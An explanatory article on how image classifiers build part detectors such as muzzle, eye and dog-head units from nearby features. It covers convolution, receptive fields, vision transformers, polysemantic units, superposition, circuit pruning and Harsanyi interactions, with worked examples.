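# Part detectors in image classifiers: concepts made of nearby visual features

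## What are parts, features and units in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. The usual training set in this field is ImageNet, with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them breeds of dog. The labels name whole objects and don't identify parts, such as a dog's muzzle. Yet researchers who examine trained networks report internal quantities that rise when a muzzle, an ear or an eye is in view, which they call part detectors.

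A part is a region of an object that people can recognise, name and outline, such as the muzzle in a photograph of a dog. A feature is a property of the image that the network computes as a number, such as the presence of a curve at a certain place. A unit is any single quantity inside the network that a researcher picks out for testing. To call a unit a muzzle detector is to claim that it responds where a muzzle is present and not elsewhere. This claim can be false even if the photographs that produce the unit's strongest responses all show dogs.

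### Convolution and activation maps

The older of the two main designs is the convolutional network. Its basic operation, convolution, uses a small grid of weights called a filter. Suppose the dog photograph is in shades of grey, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and the filter is three pixels by three, with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value of the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. The sum is close to zero over an even stretch of grass. Where the filter straddles the edge of an ear, with dark fur (20) on the left and pale grass (200) on the right, the sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 20 = 540. The network then shifts the filter by a pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. A further step usually replaces negative sums with zero, so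 the result for an edge with its dark side on the right is zero.

The output is a new grid of numbers, called the activation map, with one number for each position of the filter. The numbers are high along every vertical edge that is dark on the left, wherever the edge is in the photograph, because the filter's weights are the same at every position. A convolutional layer has many filters, and each produces its own map, called a channel.

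The next layer's filters work on these maps instead of on pixels, so each weight there applies to one earlier feature at one relative position. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read such weights directly in *Zoom In*. A positive weight means that the earlier feature, at that position, raises the later unit's response, and a negative weight means that it lowers the response. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the features that develop across the layers of GoogLeNet, which most of this literature calls InceptionV1. Edges come first, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

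### Receptive fields

A unit in the first layer of the example depends on nine pixels, which is enough for a scrap of the ear's outline and hopeless for a muzzle. Depth changes this. The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can influence its response at one position, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a plain stack of layers. If the filter in layer 1 is k₁ wide and moves s₁ pixels at a time, and so on upwards, the width is

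r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

Three layers of 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time give a receptive field 7 pixels wide. If the first layer moves two pixels at a time instead, the width is 11. The last layers of well-known networks have far wider receptive fields: 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, which is more than twice the width of the dog photograph. The step sizes of successive layers multiply, so neighbouring positions of ResNet-50's final map lie 32 pixels apart in the image. The map of the whole photograph is therefore only about seven positions on a side, and the muzzle is one or two positions wide.

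These widths overstate the region that most affects a unit's response, because pixels near the centre have more paths through the layers than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a pixel's influence falls with distance from the centre in a bell-shaped curve, and that the influential region covers only a fraction of the theoretical field.

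A wide receptive field makes a unit hard to name. Olah's slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, give the example of unit 4b:409 of InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of dog heads. The unit could instead be a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector of some fur texture that only heads have. The photographs alone cannot rule out these alternatives, since dog heads have snouts and fur. Olah therefore used feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the unit's response. The resulting picture combined snout, eyes and fur in one overall structure, which favours the dog head interpretation.

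### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the other main design, the vision transformer. It first cuts the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels, with patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches. With P = 16, the dog photograph becomes 196 patches, and the muzzle covers about nine. The network turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the "Base" version of the model, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The sum is called a patch token. The network processes the patch tokens together with one extra token that doesn't represent any patch, and computes the label from the extra token's final state.

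The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention. In each layer, every token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. Even in the first layer, the token over the dog's muzzle can therefore use information from the tokens over its eyes, its tail or the grass in the far corner. A convolutional filter is restricted by design to a neighbourhood, whereas a transformer has to learn from its training data which patches are next to each other.

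It does learn this, given enough data. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which compute separate mixtures. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far away, on average, each head gathers its information. In the lowest layers, some heads gathered it from close to their own patch and others from across the image. In the highest layers, all heads gathered it from across the image. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet, without a further set of 300 million images, did not develop the short-range heads in their early layers and classified much worse. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that local information is useful even to a network that doesn't have to use it.

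*Teaching Matters* (2022) describes some short-range attention heads that attend evenly to the area around a patch and others that attend to only one side. Every model examined in the paper had one-sided heads. The difference matters for detecting parts because an even head can register that a nose is near an eye, but not whether the nose is above or below it.

Despite this mixing, Raghu and colleagues found that a patch token in the final layer most resembles the image at its own location. Positions in a ResNet's last layer were much less specific to a location, though the result depends on how the transformer produces its label. One can therefore take a single number from each of the 196 patch tokens, arrange the numbers in a 14 × 14 grid and read the grid as an activation map. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) treats a position in a convolutional map and a token in a transformer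 as equivalent places to read a unit.

### Channels, directions and dictionary entries

The simplest unit to test is a channel, which is a grid of responses, one per position. Many authors use "neuron" for both the whole grid and a single cell of it. In a transformer, the counterpart is one fixed entry of the token vector, such as the 28th of 768, read at every patch.

A single channel isn't necessarily the right thing to look at, however. At each position, a layer with 768 channels produces 768 numbers, which define a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted sum of channels, such as 0.8 times channel 12 plus 0.6 times channel 40. It gives one number per position, as a channel does, so it also has an activation map. A single channel is a direction in which all weights but one are zero. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the longer article behind Google's post,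 reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single channels do. Well-chosen directions can be more interpretable than single channels. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) studied a neuron that responded to apples, sports scenes and a few net-like patterns. They grouped the images that activated it most and found two directions that each matched one kind of image more cleanly than the neuron did.

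The third kind of unit is an entry in a learned dictionary. Researchers train a second, smaller model, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction and a rule for how strongly it is present at a given position. At most positions, most entries have a strength of zero. The dictionary is usually several times larger than the layer. Bağcı and colleagues used a dictionary of 6,144 entries for DINOv2, a vision transformer with 768 numbers per token, so the dictionary was eight times as large as the layer.

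Such dictionaries can reveal features that no single channel shows. InceptionV1 has a well-studied family of channels that respond to curves, each at a different angle, but some angles have no channel. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports dictionary entries that respond to curves at several of the missing angles. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extends the method to the network's later layers.

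Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a network's activations only approximately. When Bağcı and colleagues replaced DINOv2's activations with reconstructions from three common types of sparse autoencoder, classification accuracy fell from 84.3 to about 82 per cent. To that extent, a dictionary entry that closely matches muzzles describes a network slightly different from DINOv2.

### What "concept" means

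Papers on this subject often say that a unit "represents a concept". Parts are one kind of concept, and colours, textures and whole objects are others. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, the philosopher Räz (2023) adopts a deliberately undemanding account, on which having a concept means having certain abilities and requires neither consciousness nor mental states. Following Frege, he distinguishes a concept's extension from its meaning. The extension is everything that falls under the concept, so the extension of "cat" is all cats. The meaning includes the concept's relations to other concepts, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has a head, four legs and fur.

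A person who outlines muzzles in a thousand photographs records part of the extension of "muzzle", the set of things the word applies to. The outlines don't record that a muzzle belongs to a head, sits below the eyes and ends in a nose. A unit could respond inside every outline without detecting any of those relations. It might respond to short fur around a dark spot, and in photographs of dogs nobody would notice the difference. Räz gives a similar example from work on scene classifiers, where researchers matched a unit with "airplane" but the network may have picked up a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He traces the problem to Quine's point that the same pointing gesture is compatible with many meanings.

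Räz allows that networks may store more than collections of examples. A network that sorts cats, dogs and cows can use fur, heads, paws and eyes to recognize both cats and dogs, while horns are evidence for a cow and against the other two. If its internal units really do correspond to these features in this way, the network has learned some relations between concepts that the labels did not state. Räz thinks existing methods give evidence that this happens, but are unreliable for identifying exactly which concept a unit represents.

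### Polysemantic units

Another difficulty is that no single description fits some units. The best-known example is unit 55 of the layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, or 4e:55 for short. *Feature Visualization* showed in 2017 that it responds to cats, foxes and cars. Three years later, Olah and colleagues described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs.

Olah and colleagues call this unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Feature visualisation produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, with no common pattern behind them. They therefore reject the explanation that these things share some subtle cue, although the two round lights and grille of a car might resemble a face.

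InceptionV1 also has a unit that responds to dog heads facing either left or right. The two views look different, but they are related because both show dog heads, so the unit counts as a detector of one thing. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), the earliest mention in machine learning of units that respond to unrelated things is in a 2016 paper on "multifaceted" neurons, a broader term that covers units responding to either related or unrelated things.

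Polysemantic units occur in other networks too. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower. They looked for a shared cue in the channel's inputs by calculating how much each channel of the preceding layer contributed for each class, then comparing the two profiles. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for profiles of identical shape, was 0.47. This is only just below their cut-off of 0.5, so on its own it is weak evidence that the cues differ. They got stronger evidence by sorting the incoming connections into two groups and giving each group its own channel. One new channel responded to the clocks and barely to the cauliflower, and the other did the reverse. Bağcı and colleagues apply a similar procedure to transformers,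 and illustrate it with a last-layer neuron of DINOv2 that responds to dogs, violins and oceans.

Hesse and colleagues mention two possible reasons why training would produce such units. The network's features may lie along directions that do not coincide with single channels, so each channel responds partly to several features. Or the layer may hold more features than it has channels, so features have to share channels, an arrangement known as superposition. Olah and colleagues favour superposition because of a case they traced in InceptionV1. The layer mixed4c has a unit that responds to cars and little else, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to other things, dogs in particular. They explain that this frees a unit for something else, and that as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, later layers can use the other units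 to distinguish them.

It is harder to say how common polysemantic units are. Olah wrote in his slides that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and he listed how widespread polysemanticity is as an open question. Polysemantic units can be mistaken for part detectors. Someone who tested 4e:55 only on images of animals would take it for a detector of cat faces and legs, because they would never see it respond to cars.

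## When is a learned concept a combination of nearby features?

A muzzle detector is a combination of nearby features if its response comes mostly from a few simpler features, such as a nose and some short fur, at particular places close to one another. In a convolutional network, part of this is true automatically, because every unit computes a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood of the layer below. The response of a unit at position p is

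a(p) = ReLU( Σₖ Σ_d w(k, d) · f(k, p + d) + b )

Here f(k, p + d) is the strength of feature k at position p + d, where d is a small offset such as "one step up". A 3 × 3 filter has nine offsets, including zero. The weight on feature k at offset d is w(k, d), and the bias b is a constant learned in training along with the weights. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. The edge filter on the dog photograph was the simplest case, with brightness as its only feature and a bias of zero.

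Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) state the same rule in terms of kernels in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. A kernel is the small grid of weights that connects one input channel to one output channel. A unit with 256 input channels and a 3 × 3 filter has 256 kernels, and so 2,304 weights.

### An eye unit worked by hand

Suppose a unit has three input features: a dark disc at the centre (weight 2), an edge that curves over it one step above (weight 1.5) and an edge that curves under it one step below (weight 1.5). The bias is −4. Each feature is 1 where it is present and 0 elsewhere. When all three are in place, the total is 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 − 4 = 1, and the unit responds. Without the lower edge the total is −0.5, and without the disc it is −1, so ReLU gives zero in both cases.

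The table keeps the weights fixed and changes only the bias.

| Features in place | Weighted sum | Response, bias −4 | Response, bias −2.5 | Response, bias −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One curved edge | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Disc | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both curved edges | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Disc and one edge | 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| All three | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

With a bias of −4, the unit responds only when all of the features are present. With −2.5 it needs any two, and with −1 it needs only one. Depending on the bias, the same weights can therefore describe an eye detector or a unit that responds to almost anything round.

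These rules are exact only because the features are either 0 or 1. Real features have no upper limit. A disc of strength 3 contributes 6, which overcomes a bias of −4 even when no edges are present. Trained units tend to behave like graded sums, responding more strongly to more complete patterns. In the third layer of InceptionV1, for example, the units for lines and tiny curves respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shapes.

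The layout matters because each weight applies to a feature at a particular offset. If the two curved edges swap places, both are still in the neighbourhood, but each is now at an offset where its weight is zero, so the sum drops to 2 and the unit doesn't respond. If training had given each feature the same weight at all nine offsets, the unit would respond to the three features in any arrangement. We can therefore tell whether a single unit is sensitive to layout by checking whether its weights vary with d, but testing the whole network takes experiments with scrambled parts.

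A negative weight works like "not". If the eye unit had a weight of −2 on greenness, a dark berry between two curved leaves would give 5 − 2 − 4 = −1, so the unit would not respond. Some units in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer detect the absence of colour, and almost all of their large weights are negative weights on colour features. Other units in InceptionV1 work like "any of these". The edge filter in the earlier example responds only to edges that are dark on the left, but some units in the second layer have positive weights on both that kind of filter and its opposite, so they respond whichever side is dark.

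The formula describes every convolutional unit, including the ones nobody can interpret, so fitting it isn't evidence that a unit has learned a combination of nearby features. The claim about a muzzle detector is informative only if a few terms account for most of the response and people can identify the features in those terms. The pixels that produce those features must also be close together, which small offsets don't guarantee.

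### Two senses of "local"

A response can be called local because it appears at one place on the activation map or because only pixels near that place affect it. The two meanings coincide in the first layer, since a 3 × 3 filter's response depends on nine pixels and appears at their center.

In deep layers, the place where a unit responds may not show which parts of the image it depends on. A unit near the end of ResNet-50 may respond only over the dog's muzzle, but its receptive field is wider than the photograph, so the eyes, the collar or the grass may have raised the response. The offset d in the formula counts steps on the map of the layer below, and in the last layers of ResNet-50 one step is 32 pixels. Opposite corners of a 3 × 3 filter there are 64 pixels apart horizontally and vertically, and each of the features it combines already depends on a much larger region.

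Attention loosens the connection further. Leaving out the steps around it, a self-attention head computes a new vector for the patch token at p as

x′(p) = Σ_q α(p, q) · V x(q)

where q runs over all the tokens, V is a learned matrix, and the mixing weights α(p, q) add up to 1. Nothing in the formula keeps q close to p, and because the mixing weights depend on the tokens' contents, the weight for "one step up" can differ from one photograph to the next. A transformer feature that responds on the foreheads of animals may therefore depend on the ears or on the whole animal. The opposite can happen too: attention could carry information about the muzzle to a token over the grass, and the response would then appear far from the pixels that caused it.

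To test whether a learned concept is a combination of nearby features, one can mask everything outside the neighbourhood. One records the unit's response at the position where it peaks, replaces all the pixels outside a window around that position with a neutral value, and runs the network again. If the response at that position hardly changes, the pixels inside the window are sufficient. Shrinking the window step by step gives the smallest region that sustains the response. Masking the window and keeping the rest of the image tests whether the response needs those pixels.

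Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, use this kind of masking as a step in a larger method. They first divide an image into segments by grouping similar activations. Activations from the full image may include information from outside a segment, so to determine what each segment contains, they set every pixel outside it to zero, resize the result to the network's input size and compute new activations.

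Masking adds a flat black surround with a sharp border, which is unlike anything in the training photographs, and the border is itself an edge. For the eye unit, a round window could even supply the missing curves. Resizing changes the image too, because a muzzle that was two positions wide now fills the frame. A drop in the response may therefore come from the mask and not from the loss of context, which is a reason to repeat the test with a grey, blurred or randomly chosen surround.

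### Curves, eyes and dog heads in InceptionV1

The best evidence that trained networks build features the way the eye unit does comes from their weights. Olah and colleagues examined the weights of units in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit takes most of its input from simpler detectors of lines and shorter curves.

The weights between one early curve detector and one later one form a 5 × 5 grid. When both respond most to the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, with zeros and small negative weights around them. The later unit adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. If the early detector's orientation differs slightly from the later one's, the weights are larger towards the end of the curve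 that it fits better. For a later unit that responds most to a different angle, the whole pattern rotates by the difference.

These grids simplify what InceptionV1 computes. The network compresses many channels into a few, applies ReLU, and then applies the 5 × 5 filter. To make the grids, Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU between them.

The earliest part detectors use curves. Mixed3a, one layer before the curve detectors just described, already has units for small circles and for eyes, which combine early curves with a rudimentary circle detector from the layer below. They are built much like the hand-worked unit. Mixed3b has detectors for parted fur, whose weights arrange simpler fur features so that the hairs converge, and some crude detectors for very small heads. Many other units in that layer seem to be early forms of body-part detectors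 but still respond to many other things.

Olah and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a set of features and the weights that connect them. The most elaborate circuit they describe in *Zoom In* detects dog heads and spans four layers. For three of those layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, and each pathway inhibits the other through negative weights. Units at the end take positive input from both pathways, so they respond to a dog's head facing either way.

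The effect of the negative weights is easier to see in a reduced version. Let L and R be the strengths of the left-facing and right-facing detectors at one place, and compute

L′ = ReLU(L − R), R′ = ReLU(R − L), H = L′ + R′

H is 1 if only one of L and R is 1, and 0 if both are. The final unit therefore responds to either orientation alone but not to both together, a pattern called exclusive or. Olah and colleagues claim only that the real circuit has some properties of this kind. The negative weights act only over short distances, so the responses to two dogs facing each other across a lawn needn't cancel out.

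Position also matters inside the circuit. Some units respond to a head joined to a neck, and they have positive weights for the head only on the side where it should be. In the last step, the weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout is at the same point in either case.

A network could recognise dog heads more simply, by giving eyes, fur and snout equal weights at every offset and accepting them in any order. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced the more complex solution. They also report more direct connections from the parts of the head to the later head detectors, which bypass the two pathways. The network therefore contains both a complex solution and a simpler one, and their description of the weights doesn't establish how much each contributes.

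### The car unit and superposition

The car unit in layer mixed4c has an even simpler layout. Its weights favour windows at the top of the filter and wheels at the bottom. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with one image for each position in the filter. They treat the unit's weights on all the input channels at that position as a single direction and apply feature visualisation to it. The upper images resemble windows and the lower ones resemble wheels. Because the method produces only one image per position, it would not show that a unit responds to two unrelated features at the same position.

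The next layer holds this car signal in superposition with dogs and other things. A toy example shows how two units can carry three features that later units can still tell apart. One kind of dog sets the two units to (1, 0), another kind sets them to (0, 1), and a car sets them to (1, 1). A later unit with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1 responds only to the car. Another, with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, responds only to the first kind of dog, and one with weights of −1 and 1 and no bias responds only to the second.

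The scheme fails if both dogs appear at the same place, because the two units then have the values (1, 1), the same as for a car, so features can share units only if they seldom occur together. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n, so a large layer can hold many more features than it has channels, with only a little interference between any two.

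Superposition is a serious obstacle to reading weights. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that we can't consider separately. A muzzle feature spread over many channels might not be noticeable in any single one.

Hamblin and colleagues tested the rival explanation of polysemantic units, that they respond to a shared cue people overlook. They studied a unit in the fifth convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet that they had trained to keep many weights near zero. The unit responds to the faces of terriers and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They looked for the smallest set of kernels that preserved its response to the terriers, then did the same for the cylinders. If the unit were detecting a shared cue, the two sets should have been much the same. But as they shrank each set, it lost the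 response to the other category well before it lost the response to its own. The two sets shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. When they instead split the images into two random halves, each with terriers and cylinders, the two sets of kernels were largely the same. This is good evidence against a hidden common cue, at least for this unit. They found the same kind of separation for a unit that responds to monkey faces and written text.

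### Checking the weights by rebuilding, editing and pruning

A diagram of windows above wheels leaves out thousands of other connections. Voss and colleagues generally look at the largest weights, and they say they don't know how much of the computation depends on the many small ones. Multiplying weights across layers can also hide a strong effect completely. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond where fine texture meets coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. They work much like the reduced dog-head circuit, with L and R standing for fine texture on the left and on the right. Multiplying the weights ignores the two ReLUs, so H becomes (L − R) + (R − L), which is zero for every image. The calculation then shows no influence from fine texture, even though the unit depends on it.

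The most thorough check is to rebuild a feature from the explanation alone. Olah's slides describe a small Python program the team wrote to fill in the weights of several hundred units over five layers, ending in curve detectors, without copying the trained values. The reconstruction involves around 50,000 parameters. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) found that the hand-made detectors approximated InceptionV1's own on artificial curves across a range of radii and orientations. The reconstruction handles colours and textures less well than the original, so the explanation covers the geometry of curve detection better than its other aspects.

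No published account describes rebuilding the dog-head circuit in this way. *Zoom In* announced a later test that would edit the circuit's weights. Olah's slides report one edit, in which removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks causes the network to misclassify animals that face right, as one would predict from the diagram. The slides give no figures, though, and the result would be weaker evidence for the circuit if the edit also caused errors on left-facing animals.

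Hamblin and colleagues turned the check into a procedure that applies to any unit. To score a kernel, they multiply each number in its output map by the rate at which the unit's response changes with that number, then average the absolute values of the products. They delete the lowest-scoring kernels and leave the remaining weights unchanged. They measure success by the correlation between the unit's original responses and its responses in the reduced network, over 2,000 ImageNet images.

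One unit in AlexNet's third convolutional layer is a very clear example of a concept made of a few nearby features. Just 13 of the 12,864 kernels that feed into it were enough to produce responses highly correlated with those of the full unit. The unit mainly detects a magenta dot in the middle right of its receptive field, although the feature visualisation of the full unit suggested something much more complex.

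That case isn't typical. Hamblin and colleagues also pruned the circuits of all 896 units in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the version trained towards small weights, every unit still responded almost as before with half of its kernels, with a correlation above 0.99. With a fifth or less, the units differed more and more. Some kept similar responses with a thousandth of their kernels, while others degraded quickly. So only some units can be described briefly in terms of a few features. In a separate comparison across AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, kernels chosen by this kind of score preserved the responses better than kernels chosen by the size of their weights, which is a problem for interpreting a network by following its biggest weights.

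In the same study, Hamblin and colleagues tested a circle detector in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer with quarter-circle arcs of various sizes and angles. A single arc was usually enough to produce a positive response. They then pruned the circuit to preserve the response to one arc. The smaller circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. A second circuit, pruned for an arc at a different angle, shared less than a tenth of its kernels with the first. The detector therefore adds up separate pieces, one for each part of the circle. Right-angled corners produced negative responses, and again different kernels handled different angles. Without this inhibition, the detector might have responded to a square as if it were a circle, because a corner partly resembles an arc at its two ends.

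Inhibition may also explain an odd result for whole categories. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports a similar pruning of the circuits leading to a network's output units, with a score for how well each reduced circuit does the original unit's job. As connections were removed, the score at first rose, peaking at 188 per cent of the full network's score with a median of about 13 per cent of the connections left. A median of 5 per cent was still enough for 85 per cent of the full network's score. The suggested explanation, which remains a hypothesis, is that the full network needs inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, much as the left-facing and right-facing heads do.

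### Tracing concepts across layers

All of these checks cover one unit or category at a time, and most treat a feature as a single channel. Kowal and colleagues instead look for concepts in every layer at once and measure the links between those concepts. After masking the image segments as described above, they group the segments' activations in each layer and treat the centre of each group as a concept.

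To measure a link, they train a simple classifier to separate examples of the earlier concept from random images, which gives a direction in the earlier layer. The strength of the link is the proportion of the later concept's segments for which a small step in that direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the centre of the later concept. They repeat the calculation with different random images and discard links that fail a significance test.

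For the class "tow truck" in VGG16, the method links wheels and patches of asphalt in the eighth convolutional layer to "wheel on the road" in the ninth. For the class "jay" in GoogLeNet, it links tree branches, background and parts of birds in a middle layer to whole birds in a later one. Both examples mix parts of the object with its surroundings, so a concept that an observer would label "wheel" may depend on the road.

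Two tests by Kowal and colleagues show that the links their method finds are not arbitrary. Across 50 ImageNet classes, they suppressed one randomly chosen concept in each of four layers, and accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. In VGG16 and a vision transformer, they also found that concepts with stronger chains of links to a class tended to produce higher scores for that class when they gave the network only the concept's segments.

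These links are still much weaker evidence than a set of weights. A link of 0.9 means that a step towards "wheel" helps in 90 per cent of cases, but it doesn't measure how much the step helps. The grouping step averages each segment's activations over all positions, so the resulting concept does not explicitly record whether the wheel was above or below the asphalt. The combinations are also larger than the car diagram suggests. Kowal and colleagues analysed every layer of three networks and found that the branching factor, which measures how widely the links spread, ranged from 5 to 15 before falling to about 2 near the output.

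Two newer papers try to make such graphs more exact. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) argues that the concepts of Kowal and colleagues don't match the network's own structure, which makes it hard to tell where a concept first appears. Its method starts from a query and automatically finds several circuits, each for a different concept relevant to the query. It also moves away from studying single neurons, on the grounds that networks spread a concept over many neurons and layers.

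*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) gives each layer its own dictionary and uses the most important entries as the points of the graph. A trace through many layers is faithful only if the dictionaries reproduce the activations closely. Repeated two-way clustering, which uses the group centres as entries, was the most accurate of three ways to build a dictionary in most layers. Sparse autoencoders tended to need more entries per position in the middle layers. The number of features that appear to make up a muzzle may therefore depend on the dictionary as well as the network.

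## How do several part detectors together signal an object?

Suppose a muzzle detector, an ear detector and an eye detector all respond to the same photograph. The simplest way for a classifier to identify a dog is to add up the evidence from each detector. It could also raise the score for "dog" when certain parts appear together, or lower it when they are in the wrong places. How the classifier combines the evidence matters most when a cushion or another animal hides part of the dog.

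### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a detection should raise the probability of a dog. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the photograph shows a dog divided by the probability that it doesn't. If "muzzle" stands for a response from the muzzle detector, then

odds(dog | muzzle) = odds(dog) × P(muzzle | dog) / P(muzzle | no dog)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A detector that responds to 90 per cent of dog photographs and 10 per cent of others has a ratio of 9. The ratios of several detectors multiply if, among dog photographs and again among the others, one detector's response carries no information about another's. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With L for a likelihood ratio,

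log odds(dog | all three) = log odds(dog) + log L(muzzle) + log L(ear) + log L(eye)

Suppose one photograph in ten shows a dog, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. If the likelihood ratios are 9 for the muzzle, 4 for the ear and 2 for the eye, detecting all three raises the odds to 1/9 × 9 × 4 × 2 = 8, or 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum: −2.20 + 2.20 + 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.08.

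The last layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum plus a bias for each class. The difference between two classes' scores is the logarithm of the odds that the network gives one against the other. The weight on a unit that detects muzzles acts as a log likelihood ratio, and the bias acts as the prior. Patch-sum classifiers such as BagNet go further and add up scores for small patches of the image to get each class score.

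The rule assumes that each detector supplies separate evidence. But all three detectors might respond to the same cue, such as a dark spot surrounded by short fur. Once the muzzle detector responded, the other two would respond whether or not there was a dog, so their ratios should be 1. Only the muzzle detector's ratio of 9 would count, making the odds even and the correct probability 0.50. A classifier that multiplied all three original ratios would count the same spot three times and give a probability of 0.89. Training can reduce this double counting because it adjusts all the weights together and can divide the weight given to the spot among the three detectors. However, that division suits photographs in which the detectors overlap as they did in the training set.

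If the detectors are independent again but a cushion hides the muzzle, a classifier that ignores the muzzle detector gets odds of 1/9 × 4 × 2 = 8/9, or a probability of 0.47. But the muzzle detector does not fire for 10 per cent of dog photographs and 90 per cent of others, so its failure to fire is evidence against a dog, with a likelihood ratio of 1/9. Including this evidence reduces the probability to 0.09.

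The right answer depends on why the muzzle unit did not respond. If a cushion covers the front of the head, it would hide a dog's muzzle and a cat's face equally well, so the missing response is almost no evidence either way and 0.47 is correct. If the front of the head is in plain view and has no muzzle, the missing response should count heavily against a dog. A fixed weighted sum cannot treat the two cases differently, because the muzzle unit's response is zero in both.

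### Parts that count only together

A dark round spot might be a button, and a patch of short fur might be a rug. Together, they could raise a classifier's score for an object by much more than the sum of what each adds alone. The Harsanyi interaction measures this surplus. John Harsanyi introduced it in 1963 for games in which groups of players earn more by cooperating. In an image classifier, the "players" are regions of the image.

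To compute it, a researcher divides the photograph into regions, masks different combinations of them and records the score for the class each time. Let u(T) be the score when only the regions in T are visible, minus the score when everything is masked. The interaction of a set of regions S is

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} u(T)

where |S| is the number of regions in S. Suppose the score for "dog" is 0 with everything masked, 1 with only the muzzle visible, 0.5 with only the ear and 2.5 with both. The interaction of muzzle and ear is 2.5 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1. So the muzzle contributes 1 alone, the ear contributes 0.5 alone, and having both adds another 1. In a pure conjunction, each part alone would score zero and the whole 2.5 would come from the pair.

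Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, use the log odds of the correct class as the score. With this score, regions have no interaction when their evidence adds up, and a negative interaction when their evidence is redundant. If the muzzle and the ear each score 1 alone and still score only 1 together, the interaction is −1, which corrects for counting the same evidence twice.

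### What interactions are said to show

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that a small number of these interactions determine a trained network's decisions, and that each interaction is a concept the network has learned. The group's 2023 paper, *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, claims to prove that a relatively simple causal graph can represent a network's reasoning about a given input.

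A theorem shows that, for any network and any masked version of the image, the score equals the score of the fully masked image plus the sum of the interactions among the visible regions. But n regions have 2ⁿ subsets, so a photograph cut into ten regions has 1,024 possible terms. The group's more interesting claim is that nearly all of these terms are close to zero.

Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that this follows from three conditions. First, no interaction involves more than some number M of regions. Second, the average score rises as more regions become visible. Third, when masking reduces the number of visible regions from m to m′, the average score stays at least (m′/m)ᵖ times what it was, for some constant p. The number of sizeable interactions of each order then grows roughly as nᵖ, unless positive and negative interactions almost cancel out.

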